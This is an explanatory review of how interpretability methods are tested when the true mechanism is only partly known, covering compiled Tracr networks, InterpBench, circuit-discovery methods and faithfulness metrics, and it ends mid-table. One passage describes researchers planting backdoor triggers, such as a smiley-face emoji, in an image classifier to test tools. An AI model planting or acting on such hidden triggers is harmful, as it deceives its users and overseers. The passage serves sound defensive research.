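# Testing interpretability methods when the true mechanism is only partly known

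## Ground truth, explanations and what a test can rule out

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Engineers choose the procedure and the training data, but they do not write the rules that the trained network follows, and nobody can work out those rules just by looking at the weights. Researchers use interpretability methods to try to recover some or all of the rules.

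Interpretability methods are hard to test on ordinary networks because nobody knows the correct answer to compare with a method's output. Researchers therefore use networks they already know something about. For example, they compile a network from a program they wrote, or train one to misbehave whenever a picture contains a certain sticker, and then check whether the method finds what they put in. The known fact is the ground truth, and it is rarely complete. Researchers who trained a network to react to a sticker know what triggers the misbehaviour, but they may not know which parts of the network carry it out.

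*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) is the classic trial of this kind. It applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502 processor while it ran three video games. Engineers understand this chip down to each of its 3,510 transistors. One of the tools was lesioning, which means removing a part to see which behaviour fails. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game when removed, so a naive reading would identify one of them as the Donkey Kong transistor. That reading is wrong because the transistors implement simple functions such as addition, and one game happened to depend on a particular adder that another game did not need. The measurements were all correct, and Jonas and Kording could tell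 that the natural conclusion was wrong only because they knew how the chip worked.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions: for every token, a head computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, and adds in a mixture of what it reads there. Other components, called multi-layer perceptrons or MLPs, transform the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as a sum:

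h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_(ℓ−1) are the vectors that enter layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ are those vectors after the attention heads have added their outputs. Since components add to the vectors and never overwrite them, a researcher can ask what each component contributed. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

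A network's activations are the numbers it computes at a given layer and position. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. GPT-2 small, an early language model that researchers still use as a test subject, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 in all.

The mechanism is the network's internal computation from input to output, and an explanation is whatever a method returns about it. One kind of explanation is a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly carries out some task. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything else, that is, replacing the other activations with zero, an average or values from another input, and checking whether the network can still do the task. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French. Researchers often model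 it as a direction in activation space, where activations further along the direction indicate more of the property. An attribution scores each word or pixel by its influence on the output, and is often shown as highlighted text or a heat map. An explanation can also be verbal, such as a sentence describing what a component responds to or the reasons a language model gives for its own answer.

### What a known fact can exclude

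Ground truth divides the explanations a method could return for a network into those that are compatible with the known fact and those that contradict it. A test can penalize the explanations that contradict the fact, but it cannot distinguish between the compatible ones. When the known fact determines only part of the mechanism, a very large number of explanations may pass.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines an equivalence class as a set of hypotheses that the available interactions cannot distinguish. Its example is a pair of iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up cannot tell them apart, but a magnet can.

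*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, describes a small network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if either node is 1, so Y always equals X. The output is still correct for both inputs if only A is kept and B is set to zero, or the reverse, so A alone, B alone and the two together are all candidate circuits. Choosing the smallest circuit eliminates the pair but leaves A and B tied, and no criterion that treats the two nodes alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged. Interventions can distinguish the three circuits. If A is forced to 1 while X is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both nodes.

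The empty circuit, with both nodes set to zero, always outputs 0, which is wrong exactly when X is 1. If X is 1 for one input in a hundred, this circuit reproduces the network's output 99 percent of the time, even though it contains nothing. Explanations that score well on a metric although their content is empty or false are degenerate.

Adding questions to a test can only shrink the set of explanations that match the correct answer to every question. In the toy network, it was obvious which question to add. In a large network, where redundant pathways may be active on only some inputs, finding interventions that distinguish the candidate explanations is an unsolved problem.

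### Four levels of claim

Explanations also differ in their subject. They may concern what the model does, which part of the input matters, where in the network the computation happens, or which algorithm the network runs. One well-studied case includes a claim of each kind. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary".

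The claim about behaviour is that the model gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name. It did so 99.3 percent of the time over 100,000 such sentences, and anyone can check this without looking inside the network. The claim about the input is that the names matter, particularly that one of them occurs twice. When Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, the sentences no longer had a single plausible answer. The claim about location is that 26 of the 144 attention heads produce most of this behaviour. The claim about the algorithm is that the network finds all the names, discards any that occurred before and outputs the remaining one, with a particular group of heads responsible for each step.

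An answer at one level leaves the others largely open. A model that always repeated the first name in the sentence would also produce "Mary" here, so one correct completion does not show which words matter. Knowing that the repeated name matters does not identify a particular head. A correct list of heads does not determine the algorithm either, as the Donkey Kong transistor shows. What counts as part of the circuit also depends on what the experimenter has already removed. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy the name to the output, other heads that normally do not do this job took it over. The levels also do not form a strict order. A three-step algorithm predicts the behaviour and shows which words matter without specifying where in the network it is carried out.

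In *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability tools, the ground truth is a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the input that gives the model's behaviour exactly. The benchmark scores a tool by how much better it predicts the model's behaviour on new inputs than black-box methods do, which use only inputs and outputs. The tree doesn't show how the model works internally, because a network could reach the same answers in many ways.

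The fourth level is the least settled. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) observe that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. They take up the narrower question of whether two models share an interpretation, which doesn't require them to state what it is. They count two interpretations as equivalent if all possible implementations of each are equivalent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) divides the scale differently, with six levels for claims about features alone. The first is the claim that some decoder can extract a property from the activations, and the last is an account that correctly predicts the effects of interventions it was not fitted to.

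The level of a claim is separate from the kind of evidence behind it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If certain activations in a layer correlate with refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, because something earlier in the network could cause both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can say that this intervention works under the conditions tested. Calling the activations *the* refusal mechanism, or expecting the same effect on a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusal), would be a further claim.

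### Three bits and forty-two

How much a test can establish depends partly on arithmetic. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve backdoors in an image classifier. A backdoor, or trojan, is a trained-in response that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, the classifier labelled almost any picture as a bullfrog if a smiley-face emoji was pasted into it. The researchers then showed people images produced by an interpretability tool and asked them to pick the true trigger from eight options.

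Identifying one of N equally likely options conveys log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. With eight options, an answer that is certain to be right conveys log₂ 8 = 3 bits. No single tool in the study helped people choose correctly more than half of the time. At that accuracy, with errors spread evenly over the other seven options, a tool conveys about 0.6 bits per question.

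Compare a circuit. The number of ways to choose 8 heads out of 144 is

(144 choose 8) ≈ 3.8 trillion, and log₂ of that is about 42 bits.

Identifying a circuit of 26 heads, the size of the one Wang and colleagues describe, takes about 95 bits. Suppose a method names eight heads for an eight-head circuit, and we learn that at least seven of them are right. That leaves 1,089 possible circuits, or about 10 bits of uncertainty, so even this imperfect answer has conveyed about 32 bits, more than ten times as much as a perfect answer to the trigger question.

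These counts assume that all options are equally likely beforehand, and a researcher who already suspects the later layers has fewer bits to find. They also overstate what the trigger test shows in one respect, because the list of eight options includes the correct one and so supplies much of the answer. A more serious problem, which the counts don't show, is that the three bits concern which input matters and the forty-two concern where the computation happens, so finding the three doesn't reduce the forty-two. Two networks can respond to the same emoji and process it with entirely different components. Asking about all twelve triggers raises the maximum to 36 bits, but still provides none about location.

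Casper and colleagues caution that implanted backdoors tend to be strong associations, so finding them may be much easier than finding a real flaw. They also question how much failure on their benchmark should count against a tool.

### Testing a method and testing a metric

The tests described so far check whether a method finds a known property of a network. Often no such property is known, so researchers fall back on a metric that scores an explanation by a measurable sign that it is true. A common metric removes the words that an attribution marks as important and measures how much the model's output changes. Such metrics also need to be tested, to see whether they give true explanations higher scores than false ones.

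They do not always agree with one another. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, ran four attribution methods on a sentence from a film review. One metric ranked the explanation from LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around a single input, as the best of the four. Another ranked it last. To decide which metrics deserve trust, Chan and colleagues defined diagnosticity:

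D(F) = P(u ≻_F v | u ≻ v)

When u and v are two explanations of the same output and u is more faithful to the mechanism, the diagnosticity of a metric F is the probability that F scores u higher than v. Given a set of such pairs, the estimate is the share that F ranks correctly. A metric that ranked pairs at random would have a diagnosticity of 0.5.

The definition requires pairs of explanations in which the truer one is already known, but if researchers could reliably tell which was truer, they would hardly need the metric. Chan and colleagues instead use pairs in which u is very likely to be truer. They take u from an established attribution method and use random scores unrelated to the model for v. They show that if the chance of a wrongly ordered pair is below ε, the estimate of diagnosticity is off by less than ε.

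Testing a metric on pairs of serious and random explanations is reasonable, but the pairs provide only a coarse ground truth. A metric can tell every serious method from random noise and still be useless for choosing between a correct explanation and a plausible wrong one, which is the choice that matters in practice. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, make harder pairs by editing facts stored in a language model. They edit one copy to store Berlin as the capital of France and another to store London. Both copies answer "No" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but an explanation that mentions Berlin is true only of the first.

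Confusing the two kinds of test leads to circular arguments. Chan and colleagues' procedure assumes that the established methods beat random scores, so a metric's success on these pairs is not evidence that the methods work. When a new method does well on a metric of unknown diagnosticity, we cannot tell whether the score reflects the quality of the method.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a then-standard type of analysis. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the pictures. If enough places are tested, some will pass any threshold by chance, and the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons.

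*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* starts from the parallel in machine learning. Attribution, circuit discovery and several other kinds of method have all returned plausible findings on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Running a method on a case where it should find nothing is a negative control, and anything it finds there is a false positive.

A standard correction deals with multiple comparisons, but a harder case arose with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Probes could tell positive from negative film reviews at every layer of BERT, a trained language model, and did far better than guessing. But no layer stood out when compared with probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still passes along information about the words in its input, and words alone can reveal a good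 deal about whether a review is favourable. Comparing the probes with guessing therefore did not separate what the trained network computes from what was already in the text.

Several distinct faults hide behind results like these:

- The finding may be unstable, and change with the random seed or the sample of data.
- Even the best explanation of the permitted kind may fit badly, as a single straight direction would if the network represented the property along a curve.
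- The measured quantity may differ from the one in the claim, as when "decodable here" turns into "computed here".
- Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, as with nodes A and B.

More data helps with the first problem but not with the last, which the paper regards as the deepest. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines this last problem for circuits by varying seven defensible choices in the analysis, and finds that the evidence for a particular circuit does not hold up when those choices change.

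The remedy on offer is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher first fixes three things: a distribution μ of questions about the network, including questions about what would happen under interventions; a set of admissible explanations; and a measure D of the gap between two answers. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q from μ of D(network's answer to q, answer that e predicts)

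The best explanation is the one with the smallest error. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation attains that minimum. If several do, the result should include all of them. On this view, an interpretability method estimates the best explanation from a limited number of runs of the network, so its output needs error bars.

The estimate also has to beat a stated alternative. One can test this by running the same method on B randomised versions of the network and counting how many score at least as well as the real one. The p-value is (1 + that count) / (B + 1), so 20 random networks are enough to get below 0.05 if none of them does. The right alternative depends on the claim. Randomising all the weights tests whether training contributed anything, while randomising only the layers above the trained word vectors measures what those layers added. In Pythia-160m, a small model, the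 word vectors alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates of place names, and the trained layers improved on this only slightly.

To meet these demands for the sentences about Mary and John, the experimenter would state which sentence templates the claim covers and say that the candidates are sets of attention heads. Specifying the candidates matters because Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact, so they assumed that the MLPs were unimportant and did not test it. The experimenter would also report the error that the best circuit still leaves, list any other circuits that do equally well, show how the result changes with a different seed or form of ablation, and run the same search on a randomised GPT-2. None of this requires retraining the model, and some of the controls need at most one extra run of it. Even so, Barez and colleagues still list missing baselines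 among the field's faults.

Realists, who think the network runs one particular algorithm and want to find it, may reject the reframing, but they have the greatest need for evidence that singles out one algorithm. Pragmatists may prefer to judge explanations by their usefulness, but a benchmark of usefulness with no control can also produce false positives. The strongest objection, which the paper concedes, is that researchers can still choose the questions and candidates so that a favourite explanation wins. The framework only makes that choice visible. The paper also acknowledges that correcting for random networks is a low bar, because clearing it rules out only the hypothesis that training made no difference. Researchers who have planted the ground truth themselves can set a more demanding control by training the same network on the same data without the plant and running the method on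 that network.

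## Networks built to contain a known circuit

Researchers get the most complete ground truth by writing an algorithm themselves and building a network that runs it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without training, so its users know what every component does and what each number passed between components represents.

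### From a program to weights

Tracr's programs are written in RASP, a language Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 so that each operation matches something a transformer can do. A RASP program works on lists with one entry per token. Some operations change each entry separately, as an MLP does. A program moves information between positions, as an attention head does, by combining two operations. "Select" marks which positions each position reads from, and "aggregate" averages the entries at those positions.

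The main example in *Tracr* computes, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "x a c x", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line makes each position read from itself and all earlier positions. The third line averages the first line's values over those positions and gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

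Tracr compiles this in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph, with the tokens and their positions as starting points and a node for each operation.
2. It works out which values each node can take. There are finitely many, because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite.
3. It translates each node separately. The line for is_x becomes an MLP, and the other two lines together become an attention head.
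4. It assigns these pieces to layers. The MLP has to come before the head that reads its result, but Tracr's transformers always start with attention and then alternate. The network therefore has an attention layer that does nothing, the MLP, the head, and a final MLP that does nothing.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the vectors that pass between layers. This network has 14 dimensions: twelve for the input, one for is_x and one for the fraction.
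6. It writes out the weight matrices.

An attention head cannot exclude a position completely, because softmax gives every token a positive weight. Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100 before the softmax, which brings the weights very close to 1/n on the n selected positions and close to zero elsewhere. The head therefore computes an almost exact average over the selected positions.

The result settles claims at all four levels. The circuit consists of one MLP and one attention head. A method's output is wrong if it includes the first attention layer or describes the head as copying the latest x.

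RASP is hard to write, so researchers had few such networks to test on. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tried using language models to write the programs. Each program had to run, match a Python version on 1,000 inputs, pass Tracr's validator, and compile into a transformer that also matched the Python version. GPT-4-turbo, a leading model at the time, succeeded on 57 of 101 tasks with five attempts at each, although it solved 96 percent of the tasks in Python. Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the missing programs by hand, for a total of 121.

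### Why compiled networks are too easy

Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have weights and activations that are mostly zero, and each variable has its own dimensions. Trained networks probably use superposition, representing more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. Compiled weights are so regular that Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, could train a model to translate them back into RASP. More than 70 percent of the programs it produced were functionally equivalent to the originals.

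A method might therefore succeed on compiled networks by relying on this tidiness, and Lindner and colleagues recommend treating such tests as a minimum requirement. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that failure is more informative, since any method that can interpret trained transformers should also work on compiled ones. This is plausible, but Lindner and colleagues point out that some methods may depend on properties that only trained networks have.

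They also tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing them into fewer dimensions. They kept the compiled layers fixed and trained only a matrix that compresses the vectors passing between layers. The running-fraction network worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed network for sorting numbers was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs no longer matched those of the original (their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was about 0.8). The original stored each number's target position using a separate dimension for each possible position, while the compressed network appeared to store it as a single quantity. Compression made the network more realistic, but the compiler's notes no longer described it correctly.

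### Training a network to follow a circuit

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train transformers, starting from random weights, to follow given circuits. The benchmark contains 86 such networks. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs, including 59 from TracrBench, and one follows a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues described for the sentences about Mary and John.

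The training builds on interchange intervention training (IIT), a method by Geiger and colleagues. An interchange intervention runs a network on an input b but gives one component the activations it would have on another input s. Suppose b is "x a c x" and s is "a a a a". If someone swaps is_x in the running-fraction program in this way, the program outputs 0 at every position. A network that follows the program should do the same when its corresponding MLP undergoes the swap. The IIT loss penalizes any disagreement:

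L_IIT = sum over b, s of Loss( IntInv(H, b, s, V), IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)) )

Here H is the compiled program, N is the network in training, V is a variable of the program, and Π(V) is the part of N that the researchers assigned to V. IntInv(N, b, s, U) is the output of N on input b when the activations of U are set to the values they take on input s.

Training with this loss never intervenes on components that have no counterpart in the program. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the danger with a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three components, only one of which belongs to the circuit. For example, the assigned component could compute 3x + 2 while the other two compute x and −x, with the output being the sum of all three. The extra terms cancel, so the network's output is always correct. The network also passes every IIT test, because the extra terms still cancel when the assigned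 component gets its value from another input. But if the base input is 1 and only the component that computes x gets its value from a source input of 5, the output changes from 5 to 9, even though this component is supposedly outside the circuit.

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a term for these components:

L_strict = sum over b, s of Loss( y_b, IntInv(N, b, s, U) )

U is now a component outside the circuit, and y_b is the correct answer for b. In the example, the term compares 9 with 5 and pushes the network to stop using the extra component. A third loss trains the network to answer correctly when there is no intervention. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until they passed every test of both kinds on held-out data.

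The added term mostly works. In the 16 main networks, swapping a component outside the circuit changed the output at most 9 percent of the time, and in 12 of them practically never. With IIT alone, several components outside the circuit had large effects. Gupta writes on a personal web page about the project, *InterpBench* (2024), that the added term drastically shrank the activations of some of them. Gupta also points out a gap in the theory behind IIT. Geiger and colleagues' argument that zero loss makes the program a faithful abstraction of the network considers only interventions on assigned components.

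### Three ways to search for a circuit

Most of the methods Gupta and colleagues tested look for edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 of them.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. ACDC starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each component, it takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces the value each edge carries with the value it would carry on a corrupted input, where the task does not arise. If this increases the output's distance from the original by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently. A higher threshold leaves a smaller circuit. The procedure is slow because every edge needs its own run of the network.

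Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score each edge by

score(e) = | (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e |

where e_clean and e_corr are the edge's activations on the normal and the corrupted input, and L measures performance on the task. The derivative says how L responds to a tiny change in the edge, and the formula assumes that it keeps responding at the same rate all the way. The k edges with the highest scores form the circuit. The method needs only two forward runs and one backward pass, however many edges there are. The price is accuracy: in a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates matched the measured effects poorly (R² = 0.27).

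EAP's estimate is worst when the network's confidence in its answer is so high that a tiny change to an activation makes no difference. EAP then gives the edge a score near zero, even if replacing the activation completely would reverse the answer. A variant with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, avoids this by applying the replacement in stages, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes, and averaging the derivatives across them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, credits the variant to Hanna and colleagues.

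Gupta and colleagues also tested subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components or edges, with a penalty for each one it keeps.

### Scoring the recovered edges

All these methods have a setting that makes the circuit larger or smaller, and a comparison at one setting could favour any of them. Researchers therefore usually score each method across all settings. At each setting, they compute the share of true edges that the method found and the share of other edges that it wrongly included. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. For a method that scores edges individually, the AUROC is the probability that a random true edge scores higher than a random false one. Suppose two true edges score 0.9 and 0.4 and three false ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The true edge scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores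 give 0.5 on average.

A method with a high AUROC can still include many false edges, because edges outside the circuit usually far outnumber those in it. In one GPT-2 small task, ACDC selected 68 edges. If the true circuit has 68 edges out of 32,000, wrongly including 1 percent of the others adds about 320 false edges.

Circuits seem harder to find in SIIT networks than in networks compiled with Tracr. When Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on both kinds of network for the same tasks, its edge AUROC was higher on the SIIT network for only five tasks.

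ACDC did best overall across the 16 main networks. The table compares its AUROCs with those of the other methods. The middle column gives the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, with ties counting half.

| Other method | Probability that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
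| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.54 | 0.03 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. That conclusion is a little too strong, since 16 networks may be too few to show a modest difference. The gap between EAP and EAP-IG is much clearer.

These results partly reverse earlier ones. Syed and colleagues had found that EAP did better than ACDC on two of three tasks. They used circuits worked out by hand as ground truth, and such circuits can be wrong. Gupta and colleagues checked the published circuit for the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 small and found that some components outside it affected the output more than some inside it. Swapping the activations of the first MLP, which Wang and colleagues had not studied, changed the answer 99.9 percent of the time.

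But the new ranking may also partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made their networks. They found that the gradients in the SIIT networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfection, and EAP handles small gradients badly. They call the benchmark a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that fails on it will also fail on large language models. This doesn't follow for EAP, because its failure may come from the unusually small gradients in these networks.

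A more recent comparison found smaller differences. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran EAP and EAP-IG on the same 16 networks and the Mary and John network, and counted the edge errors in each circuit. EAP averaged 3.61 errors and EAP-IG 2.98, and about three quarters of the errors were missed edges. The paper's own method, CircuitLasso, averaged 3.16 errors without intervening on the network. It fits a sparse linear regression that predicts each component's activations from those of earlier components. Correlations were evidently enough to find these circuits, but they might be less reliable in a large model, where many components carry related information that the model doesn't use for the task.

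The form of ablation can change a method's results even when every weight is known. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on two compiled networks, one of which computes a running fraction. ACDC did poorly when they replaced activations with values from a corrupted input, but recovered the circuits perfectly when they replaced them with zeros. An essential edge can carry the same value on both inputs, in which case swapping the values has no effect. In the running-fraction network, for example, the attention head uses token positions, which are the same in any two inputs of equal length.

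Other researchers have reused the approach. *MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark, trains its own network with a known circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses InterpBench networks and finds that a worse circuit can score higher on faithfulness than a better one.

### What a known circuit leaves open

Researchers know how each component of a Tracr network encodes its values, but they don't know this for an InterpBench network. SIIT assigns variables to whole attention heads and whole MLPs, and only checks that swapping a component has the right effect on the output. A head could work mainly through where it reads or mainly through what it copies, and a position could be encoded as one number or as a choice among many dimensions, as in the compressed sorting network. Gupta and colleagues did not test which encoding their networks use, so they score methods at the level of whole heads.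 They suggest training on smaller parts of the activations as future work.

Another open question is whether the labelled circuit is the only one that suffices, or suffices at all. The checks on this are more extensive, with mixed results. Replacing a single component outside the circuit with its average activation had almost no effect, but replacing one with zero (zero ablation) sometimes had a large effect. In a network that compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median outside component changed the output 75 percent of the time. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits are not entirely true. They also note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable, since it can put a network into states that never occur in normal use. The strict loss allows an outside component to contribute a constant, and removing that constant can break the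 network even if the component computes nothing.

That defence works less well when the experimenters replace all outside components with their averages at once. Averaging should not affect a component that always has the same value, yet the 14 networks for classification tasks kept a median of about 90 percent of their accuracy, and one that just copies its input kept only 63 percent. The running-fraction network, whose correct output is a number between 0 and 1, came within 0.25 of the right answer in 84 percent of cases but never within 0.05. These results don't prove that a second circuit exists, because replacing so many activations together can also push a network into unusual states. But the main training procedure swapped outside components one at a time, so it could have missed components that back each other up, like nodes A and B in the toy network of the previous section. To discourage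 such backups, Gupta and colleagues swapped random groups of outside components for the 69 networks they added later.

The labels can also include unnecessary components. In the network that copies its input, at least one component of the official circuit had no effect when swapped, so a discovery method that correctly left it out would lose points.

It is also unclear how closely a network forced to follow a circuit resembles one that learned the task unaided. Gupta and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same tasks and compared them with the SIIT and compiled networks. For the running fraction task, they measured the divergence between weight distributions, which is zero when the distributions are identical. It was 0.16 between the ordinary and SIIT networks and 6.87 between the ordinary and compiled ones. They also ran ACDC at a series of thresholds, ablated everything it rejected,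 and recorded the remaining accuracy. Over five tasks, the accuracies for ordinary networks correlated at 0.80 with those for SIIT networks and at 0.57 with those for compiled ones.

Networks trained with plain IIT did slightly better on both measures, with a divergence of 0.12 and a correlation of 0.86. Gupta and colleagues consider the differences from SIIT too small to interpret. But plain IIT often fails to confine the computation to the intended circuit, so looking natural on these measures is weak evidence that a network has that circuit. The distribution of weights is an especially weak guide to the mechanism, because shuffling the weights within a matrix would not change the distribution.

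Some independent evidence suggests that unaided training can lead to similar algorithms. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote small transformers trained on algorithmic and formal language tasks as RASP programs, then used interventions to find a small part that was sufficient. They often recovered simple programs from networks that generalized to inputs longer than those in training. The result makes RASP a reasonable model for that setting, but it is little evidence about language models trained on ordinary text.

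InterpBench's networks are also very small, and each carries out a single task. Gupta and colleagues left out sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features, because these networks have too few features for a meaningful test. They propose training networks that contain many circuits. On the project page, however, Gupta doubts that the approach can scale. The number of combinations of components to intervene on grows exponentially, and getting the training to work took very long even for Tracr programs.

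## Scoring circuits by whether they preserve behaviour

Researchers have no list of true edges for an ordinary language model to check a circuit against, so they usually score the circuit by behaviour. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how closely the outputs match the full network's. They use this score, called circuit faithfulness, both to search for circuits and to choose between them.

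In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit S under a form of ablation a as

F_a(S) = − average over prompts x of D_KL( p_M(·|x) ‖ p_S,a(·|x) )

Here p_M(·|x) is the list of probabilities that the intact model M gives to the possible next tokens after prompt x, and p_S,a(·|x) is the corresponding list from the circuit. The KL divergence between two such lists is

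D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

It is zero when the lists are identical and grows when q gives a low probability to tokens that are likely under p. The minus sign makes higher scores better, so the best possible score is 0.

### What replaces the missing parts

Researchers can replace an activation with zero (zero ablation), its average over a set of prompts (mean ablation), or its value on another prompt, called the donor (resampling).

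*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling remove different information. Mean ablation and resampling remove only what varies between prompts. Every prompt about Mary and John calls for a name, so under mean ablation the rest of the network still signals that a name comes next, and the circuit only has to pick the right one. Under zero ablation the circuit must also produce the signal that a name comes next. Neither choice is wrong, but they test the circuit on different tasks.

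Even in a compiled network, where every weight is known, the correct set of edges depends on the choice of ablation. ACDC did poorly with resampling on the two compiled networks. Miller and colleagues traced this to the answer key, which listed the edges that matter under zero ablation. When they listed the edges that matter under resampling instead, ACDC and two other methods recovered both circuits perfectly.

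Experimenters also decide whether to ablate components or edges, whether to do so at every token position, and how to average the results. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies, each of which used a different combination of these choices. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for the Mary and John sentences recovered 87 percent of the model's preference for the correct name. With other reasonable combinations, the same circuit scored above 100 percent or below zero. The average also hid wide variation between prompts, a few of which scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Because of this sensitivity, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer six checks instead of one score.

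### The whole network scores perfectly

A circuit that includes the whole network gets a perfect faithfulness score of 0, because nothing is ablated and the two lists of probabilities are identical. But it explains nothing about how the network works. Faithfulness is therefore informative only together with a limit on circuit size, and a limit that suits one method may put another at a disadvantage.

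In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues deal with this by having each method produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the network's edges to all of them. They measure faithfulness with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer to a contrasting prompt, C is the circuit, N is the full network, and ∅ is the empty circuit. f is 0 for a circuit that does no better than the empty one and 1 for a circuit that matches the full network. The benchmark computes two scores from the curve of f against circuit size. CPR is the area under the curve, and it is higher for circuits that do the task well. CMD is the area between the curve and the line at 1, so it is lower for circuits that match the full network. The two scores can disagree when some components work against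 the correct answer, because leaving those components out can push f above 1, which improves CPR and worsens CMD.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD on related grounds. A method that correctly finds a strong hindering component will include that component in its small circuits, which lowers f and makes the method look worse.

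Both scores give little weight to small circuits. Each is an area measured over the share of edges included, so circuits with more than half the edges get half the weight, and those with less than a tenth get only a tenth. A method could recover nothing at any size below 5 percent and still have a CMD of 0.05 or less.

MIB covers four tasks: the Mary and John sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Only the first has a known circuit, and only in one small network that Mueller and colleagues trained for the purpose, as in InterpBench. They report an AUROC over edges for that network. The table shows it beside the CMD that the same methods achieved on GPT-2 small for the same task.

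| Method | CMD on GPT-2 small (lower is better) | AUROC on the known circuit (higher is better) |
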